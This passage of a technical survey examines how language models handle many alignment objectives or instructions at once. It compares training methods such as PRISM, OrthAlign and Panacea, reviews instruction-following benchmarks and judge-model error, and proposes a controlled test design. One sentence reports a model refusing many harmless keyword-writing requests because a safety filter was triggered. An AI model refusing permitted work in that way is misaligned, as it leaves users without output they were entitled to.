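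The researchers also varied the number of rewards in a task where the model had to call software tools. They trained first for correctness alone, then added format, then length. Correctness hardly changed with PRISM but dropped clearly with GDPO and with a version of GRPO that multiplies the rewards. A version of GRPO that adds the rewards kept correctness fairly stable but did less well on format and length.

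Three rewards are still few, and each one adds computation. PRISM's network processes every token once for each objective and once more for the negative policy, so ten objectives require 11 times the computation of a single policy. Running these passes in parallel limits the delay but not the total computation. Every positive policy also updates the same shared network, so PRISM reduces the opportunities for interference but doesn't eliminate them.

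### Separating the parameter changes

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains on the objectives one after another and is designed to stop later training from undoing earlier gains. After training for harmlessness, it identifies the directions that contributed most to the change in the model's parameters. It then restricts training for helpfulness to directions at right angles to those, and does the same for truthfulness. In theory, a small enough change in the permitted directions leaves harmlessness unaffected.

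In the clearest comparison, the researchers added this restriction to DPO and changed nothing else. With harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, the share of harmless responses rose from 71 to 94 percent, and the win rate for helpfulness rose from 60 to 66 percent. With three objectives on Llama 3, OrthAlign had the best average score, but not the best result on every objective:

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness score |
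|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 46.7% | 50.0% | 53.4 |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0 |
| RSDPO, the baseline with the best average | 80.6% | 71.9% | 63.9 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6 |

Harmlessness can get worse long before a network runs out of directions to divide among objectives. A layer 4,096 units wide could hold 256 separate sets of 16 directions. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of directions available for helpfulness from just 12 to 26, the share of harmless responses fell from 93.8 to 81.3 percent. They explain that changing a direction during training can increase its effect on an objective it had barely affected before. OrthAlign therefore limits how many directions each new objective can use, which may leave later objectives with too little room to improve.

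In Lu and Jiang's experiments, the gradients were already nearly at right angles to each other without any restriction, and accuracy still fell. Their tasks and training methods differed from OrthAlign's, so this doesn't contradict OrthAlign's results, but it suggests that separating the directions won't prevent every kind of interference.

### Beyond three objectives

Tests with two objectives can miss the problem. If two objectives have equal weights and equal variances, the covariance of each with the combined score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is their correlation, and this is never negative, however strongly they conflict. With three objectives, it can be negative. The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models agree 26 percent of the time on HH-RLHF, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.68 if the scores follow bell curves. At equal weights, a third objective that conflicted with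 harmlessness as strongly would make the covariance between harmlessness and the combined score negative.

The worked case is pessimistic because the hard objective is negatively correlated with all the others. Suppose instead that its correlations with them vary randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its covariance with the combined score then has about a 0.02 percent chance of being negative with three objectives, 5 percent with ten and 13 percent with twenty. The risk still grows, but much more slowly, because positive correlations partly offset negative ones.

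None of these four studies trained on more than three objectives at once, so they don't establish how quickly interference grows or whether the remedies still work with ten objectives. They also don't show that interference sets a maximum number of objectives for one model. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an accuracy of 0.535 when trained for accuracy alone, so its lower accuracy under joint training wasn't due to a lack of capacity for that objective. A developer who sees the score on one objective fall as more are added should compare it with the score of a model trained on that objective alone before concluding that the model is too small or had too little training data.

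## Measuring the loss as objectives are added

The most direct measurement would be to train one model on two objectives, then on four and eight, and change nothing else. Alignment researchers rarely do this. Most compare training methods on two or three objectives. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *MPO* (2025), which combines models trained on one objective each, uses helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) steers a model toward the same three with contrasting prompts and no further training. *Panacea* (2024), which introduced the method that builds preference weights into the network, is an exception and goes up to ten objectives.

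| Source | Objectives at once | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* | 1, 2 and 3 | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor |
| *Controllable Preference Optimization* | 3 | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness |
| *MPO* | 3 | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor |
| Lee and colleagues (MAESTRO) | 2 and 3 | Mostly helpfulness, harmlessness, humor |
| Yang and colleagues (MetaAligner) | Up to 4 in training | Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness |
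| *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* | Up to 5 | Five scores from the HelpSteer dataset |
| *Panacea* | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 | Styles such as humorous, formal and concise |

Testing two different numbers of objectives isn't enough to measure the effect of adding one. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* went from three objectives to five by switching to another dataset, so any change in results could be due to the data. *MPO* instead removed one of its three models. The reward for the missing objective dropped sharply, so that objective did need its own training, but this doesn't establish how much including it had hurt the other two. Liang and colleagues kept the task the same while adding rewards to PRISM, but they stopped at three.

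### Ten objectives in one model

The *Panacea* experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B and chose ten styles: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. They had the model answer a set of instructions in each style, then fine-tuned it to imitate those answers, weighting the imitation losses by the preference vector. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each style and averaged the models' parameters, as in Rewarded Soups.

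| Objectives | Hypervolume, Panacea | Hypervolume, Rewarded Soups | Weighted loss, Panacea | Weighted loss, Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Most of the drop in hypervolume from 0.50 to 0.12 comes from the added dimensions. A box that measures 0.8 along every side has a volume of 0.51 in three dimensions and 0.11 in ten. Panacea's four hypervolumes match boxes with sides of 0.79, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, so by this conversion nothing was lost as objectives were added. The conversion is rough, because a Pareto front isn't a box and the volume depends on where each scale starts.

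The weighted loss is easier to compare because the weights always sum to one. It rose about 12 percent between five objectives and ten, but this may be because the five added styles are harder to imitate.

The researchers report no sign of saturation at ten objectives, "indicating its unlimited potential", but the experiment can't support a claim that strong. They tested the ten-objective model with weights in steps of 25 percent, so at most four of the ten styles had weight at once. The network also grew slightly with each new objective, because each layer's added matrices had eight shared directions plus one per objective.

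A more serious problem is that imitation loss barely rises when objectives conflict. If formal and humorous answers each have half the weight, the policy with the lowest loss writes a formal answer half the time and a humorous one otherwise. Not knowing which style comes next adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss for a whole answer. Averaged over 200 tokens, that is about 0.003 nats per token, too little to show in figures rounded to two decimal places. A model could therefore have almost the lowest possible loss without ever writing an answer that is both formal and humorous. The results are good evidence that one network can store ten styles and switch between them, but they don't measure whether it can satisfy several objectives in one answer.

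### Instructions as a substitute

For longer lists of objectives, the best measurements come from testing how well models follow multiple instructions in a prompt. These tests are relevant to whether a model can satisfy many objectives at once because researchers check a single response against every instruction, and each instruction defines what counts as passing. A program can often do the checking, and adding an instruction takes one sentence rather than a training run.

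But training a model to be brief changes its parameters and affects its answers to every prompt, while an instruction to be brief leaves the parameters alone. Adding an instruction therefore can't cause the kind of interference that Lu and Jiang measured during training. However, a model can overlook an instruction in a long list, so instructions may need repeating in a way that trained preferences don't. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test called MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulate over a dialogue. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 points on average.

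Most of the instructions in these tests concern form, such as the number of paragraphs, and a model that follows them well can still be poor at honesty. The results apply most directly to unseen objectives, because a model has to read those from its prompt too.

### Meeting each requirement or all of them

Kutomanov designed a test in which following one instruction doesn't affect any other. The model receives a meaningless stream of nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and has to rewrite the text with every listed word replaced. Each rule has one right outcome. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had 642,430 replacements to make across 2,958 requests. It could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 percent of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number of rules fell to 18 or 19.

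This does not show that GPT-4o mini can follow all 37 rules at once. If each rule independently has a 95 percent chance of success, all 37 succeed in only 0.95³⁷, or about 15 percent, of responses. A flawless text would be rarer still, because each rule can apply in several places.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 10 met | All of 37 met | Longest list that half of responses pass in full |
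|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 2% | 6 |
| 95% | 60% | 15% | 13 |
| 99% | 90% | 69% | 68 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 692 |

If failures are independent, the longest list of objectives that half of responses can fully satisfy is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per objective. Improving the success rate on each objective from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore lengthens the list from about 69 objectives to about 690, even though the average score hardly changes.

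Failures on different objectives are rarely independent, so a developer can't calculate the share of responses that meet every objective from the average pass rate and has to count those responses directly.

### Hundreds of keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified keywords. They tested 20 models from seven providers. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68 percent of them.

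Kutomanov reports three patterns of decline as keywords were added. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost flawless up to a certain number of keywords, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the largest losses at the start. At high keyword counts, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 keywords, models missed words near the end of the list noticeably more often than words near the start, but at the highest counts they missed words evenly across the list.

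These results are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems. Arize first repeated the original test on three of the older models and got curves of the same shape, within about 10 points of the originals at 500 keywords. The new models included all 500 words, so Arize had to build a 10,000-word vocabulary to find where they failed.

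| Model | Result in the rerun |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began dropping words at about 750, missed nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half at 5,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often spent its whole output on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99 percent at up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |

The samples were small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total, and Opus refused many requests because some combinations of words set off a safety filter. Still, the improvement is large enough that it is hard to dismiss. A score of 100 percent at 500 keywords means that every report met all 500 requirements at once. A score of 99 percent at 5,000 is weaker in this respect, since a typical report would be missing 50 words.

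Keyword requirements are about as compatible as requirements can be, because the report can get longer to fit them and including "revenue" doesn't make it harder to include "logistics".

### Requirements that share one text

Lists that mix several kinds of requirement are much harder to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often a response followed every rule, with each figure based on 160 responses.

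| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 rules or more, no model produced a single perfect response.

The share of perfect responses fell by more than the number of rules alone would explain, because Sonnet 5 followed each rule less reliably as the list grew. If failures were independent, its result with ten rules would mean that it followed each one 99.4 percent of the time. At that rate, 77 percent of its responses would have been perfect with 40 rules and 60 percent with 80. The measured 23.8 percent with 40 rules implies a rate of about 96.5 percent per rule. Part of the decline may come from the essay task rather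 than the model, because every required word has to fit within the same word count.

An average over rules would have hidden some of this. The five structural rules make up half of the ten-rule list but only 3 percent of the 160-rule list. If keyword rules are easier, the average rule gets easier as the list grows.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) controlled the task more carefully. It took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gave each one between 1 and 10 instructions, using only combinations that a response could satisfy. According to figures Kutomanov quotes from the paper, GPT-4o followed 94 percent of instructions when a task had one and 85 percent when it had ten. It followed all ten in 21 percent of responses, close to the 20 percent expected if it failed each instruction independently.

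They also built a programming version with up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a 79-character line limit 97 percent of the time when that was the only rule, but 2 percent of the time alongside the other five. The number of rules can't fully explain a drop that steep. One of the other rules requires the MIT License notice, which has long paragraphs, so a model that copied the notice without breaking the lines would have violated the limit every time. As the researchers added rules, the code kept passing its tests at about the same rate.

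*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) has the most detailed results on recent models. Vasileva gave fifteen models between 1 and 12 requirements from a list of 36, such as avoiding a letter, making each sentence longer than the last, or including a sentence that correctly gives its own word count, and used programs to check all the results. The last column shows the number of requirements at which fewer than half of responses met them all.

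| Model | Single requirements met | Responses that met all | Falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 11.6% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 could therefore include 500 keywords in a report but usually failed at seven of these requirements. The kind of requirement matters far more than the number. In Vasileva's results, compliance with requirements about structure, such as sentence counts, fell twice as fast as compliance with those about words. It fell fastest for requirements that a model has to track throughout its response. Gemini 3.1 Pro met fewer individual requirements than the larger Llama but satisfied whole lists three times as often, because its failures tended to occur in the same responses.

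Averaged over all the models, the chance of meeting a single requirement fell smoothly with the number of requirements k:

72.0% · 0.922^(k−1)

Given eight requirements, models met each one 40.7 percent of the time on average and met all eight in 5.7 percent of responses. Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between two requirements for the same model was 0.067. But if models met each requirement independently 40.7 percent of the time, they would meet all eight in 0.08 percent of responses, about a seventieth of the measured rate. Most of this gap probably arises because the 40.7 percent average pools strong and weak models. A model that independently met each requirement 70 percent of the time would meet all eight in 5.8 percent of responses. Joint rates are therefore better estimated from figures for one model at a time.

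The correlations were strongest between requirements that depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences failed every requirement that involved the sentence count. Vasileva found almost no pairs in which meeting one requirement made failing the other more likely. This result applies only to compatible requirements, because a program had already removed the lists that no response could satisfy.

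That program rejected about 32 percent of random lists of four requirements and 98 percent of random lists of twelve. Both figures fit a clash rate of about 6 percent per pair. Four requirements form 6 pairs, so the chance that none clash is 0.94⁶, or 69 percent. Twelve form 66 pairs, which lowers the chance to 0.94⁶⁶, or under 2 percent. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of requirements, even a low clash rate usually makes a long random list impossible to satisfy. Preference objectives are less rigid than rules about sentences and may clash less often, but the number of pairs grows in the same way.

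Instructions from real applications are also hard to follow in full. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions written for AI agents, which average 1,723 words and about 11.9 requirements each. Kutomanov reports that even the best model tested followed fewer than 30 percent of these instructions completely. *AGENTIF* suggests splitting a task into several parts with shorter instructions.

### When a model does the judging

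A program can't decide whether a response is polite, so tests of preference objectives usually use another model as the judge. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with a program's checks on instructions that a program can verify. The table shows how often each method found that a response followed every instruction.

| Instructions | Program | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
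| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

At ten instructions, the judge's figure was three times too high. The judge also understated the decline between five and ten instructions, at 16 points instead of the program's 36. A judge that missed 60 to 70 percent of broken instructions would produce these results if errors were independent.

A judge's false rejections also compound. Kutomanov notes that the judge in SEQUOR, a test of long conversations, wrongly rejected 11.5 percent of correct answers. If a judge erred at that rate independently on each of ten objectives, a perfect response would pass all ten only 29 percent of the time. The measured pass rate would fall as objectives were added even if the model never made a mistake.

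A developer can estimate both kinds of error by testing the judge on responses that people have already graded, including some that fail exactly one objective. The developer has to do this separately for each objective, because a judge that is reliable on brevity may be unreliable on fairness.

### Whether training, size or retries help

Kutomanov describes one result from AdvancedIF, a test with 1,645 expert-written dialogues. Each dialogue has a rubric of up to 20 criteria, and a response passes only if a judge model finds that it meets them all. GPT-5's responses passed 77.9 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a response only for meeting the whole rubric raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

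This reward matches joint satisfaction exactly, so the gain is encouraging, but the reported gain is a single average over rubrics of different lengths. It could come from a small improvement on every rubric or a large one on short rubrics. If the score for ten criteria rose from 50 to 56.7 percent, half of responses could pass a list of about 12 criteria instead of 10. RECAST's training on longer lists produced a similar-sized gain on its hardest level.

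Model size made little difference in the clearest comparison available. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but the share of lists it satisfied in Vasileva's test was only 0.8 percentage points higher. The gain between OpenAI releases was much larger, from 18.8 percent of lists for GPT-5.2 to 64.2 percent for GPT-5.5. These scores don't show how much of that gain came from data, training compute, size or longer reasoning.

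Extra computation at the time of answering helped less. Vasileva had three models plan their responses before writing, with no consistent benefit. Having models check and revise their own work raised GPT-5.5's limit from seven requirements to eight but didn't help Claude Opus 4.7. Other models made five attempts at each prompt, and a program counted the prompt as a success if any attempt met every requirement. This raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 points. Five independent attempts would have added more than 50, but models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

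### A test for a particular model

No published study varies the number of trained objectives up to ten or more while also varying data, training steps and model size separately. A developer who needs an answer for a given model can combine controls from the studies above:

1. Choose 16 objectives, set a pass mark for each, and collect 500 test prompts that are not in the training data.
2. For every test prompt, find a response that passes all 16, either by writing it or by searching through many generated ones. Keep the prompts for which the search fails in a separate group.
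3. Label one pool of training responses on all 16 objectives.
4. Arrange the objectives in ten random orders. For each order, train the model on the first two, then start again from the original model and train on the first four, and do the same for eight.
5. Train one model on each objective alone, and three on the full set with different random seeds.
6. Repeat some of the runs with more labeled responses, more training steps or a larger model, changing only one of these at a time.

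Steps 4 and 5 require 49 training runs. Lee and colleagues needed about nine GPU hours for a 7B model with two objectives. At that rate, the 49 runs would take roughly 440 GPU hours.

The sets are nested so that the developer can track one objective as others are added. Random orders keep an objective from appearing harmful just because it came late in the list, a possibility that MetaAligner's ten-objective test couldn't rule out. Labeling a common pool means that adding an objective adds labels but leaves the prompts, the responses and the length of training unchanged. If the developer instead split a fixed number of labels among more objectives, each one would get less data, and the resulting loss would look like an effect of the number of objectives.

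The task should also stay the same as objectives are added. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) introduces ScaledIF, which separates the query in each IFEval prompt from its original instructions and adds ten new instructions, so the query stays the same regardless of how many instructions are listed. If the objectives appear in the prompt, the developer should also shuffle them.

For every run, the developer needs the pass rate on each objective, the share of responses that pass all of them, and the scores at regular points during training. The developer also needs a score for the task itself. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Mittal in which a single format requirement cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 percent.

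With 500 prompts, a measured rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about two percentage points. Harada and colleagues found that 500 samples were enough to fit a curve that predicts joint success to within about 10 percent. A curve fitted on lists of up to nine instructions predicted the result for ten with an average error of 0.03. This extrapolates by only one instruction, so it doesn't show that the curve would be accurate for 50 objectives.

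This design measures joint satisfaction. To measure breadth, the developer would train on all 16 objectives and test random selections of two or three. The right measure of trade-off coverage is the largest gap between the model and a policy trained for one weighting. The weightings tested should include some that spread their weight over most of the objectives. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that directly targets the worst-case weighting, so it is a useful comparison.

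### Finding the cause of a loss

The first step in interpreting the results is to separate ordinary errors from losses due to joint training. Suppose ten models trained on one objective each pass it 98 percent of the time. A single model trained on all ten passes each objective 95 percent of the time and passes all ten in 55 percent of responses. If failures were independent, the single-objective error rate would already reduce joint success to 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent. The lower pass rate under joint training would reduce it further, to 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. The remaining 5 points are lost because failures are spread over more responses than they would be by chance, as happens when meeting one objective makes another harder to meet.

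Joint training causes a loss of 22 points on each objective, from 82 to 60 percent. Varying the data, training steps and model size helps explain this loss.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Each objective keeps its single-objective pass rate, and the joint rate is close to the product | Ordinary errors adding up |
| The model passes on training prompts but fails on new ones, and more labeled responses help where more steps don't | Too little data |
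| Scores are still rising when training stops, and more steps on the same data close the gap | Too little training compute |
| Scores level off too low even on training prompts, each objective is achievable alone, and a larger model trained on the same data for as many steps succeeds | Too small a model |
| An objective peaks and then falls while others improve, and changing the weights or the way of combining rewards restores it | Interference |
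| The loss appears whenever two particular objectives are both present, however short the list, and no change in data, steps or size removes it | Contradiction |

An improvement with model size doesn't prove that the smaller model lacked capacity, because a larger model often needs fewer examples to learn the same objective. If more data also closes the gap for the smaller model, it had enough capacity. More training steps can make interference worse, as they did for accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a developer should look at the whole training curve, not only its end.

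Contradiction needs the most care, because interference between two objectives can also persist despite more data and a larger model. The responses collected in step 2 help distinguish the two. If any response passes both objectives, the training is at fault. If the search found none, the developer still needs a proof that the objectives are incompatible. Vasileva had such proofs for 444 requests, including one that banned the letter e and required the word "telephone", and no model satisfied any of them.
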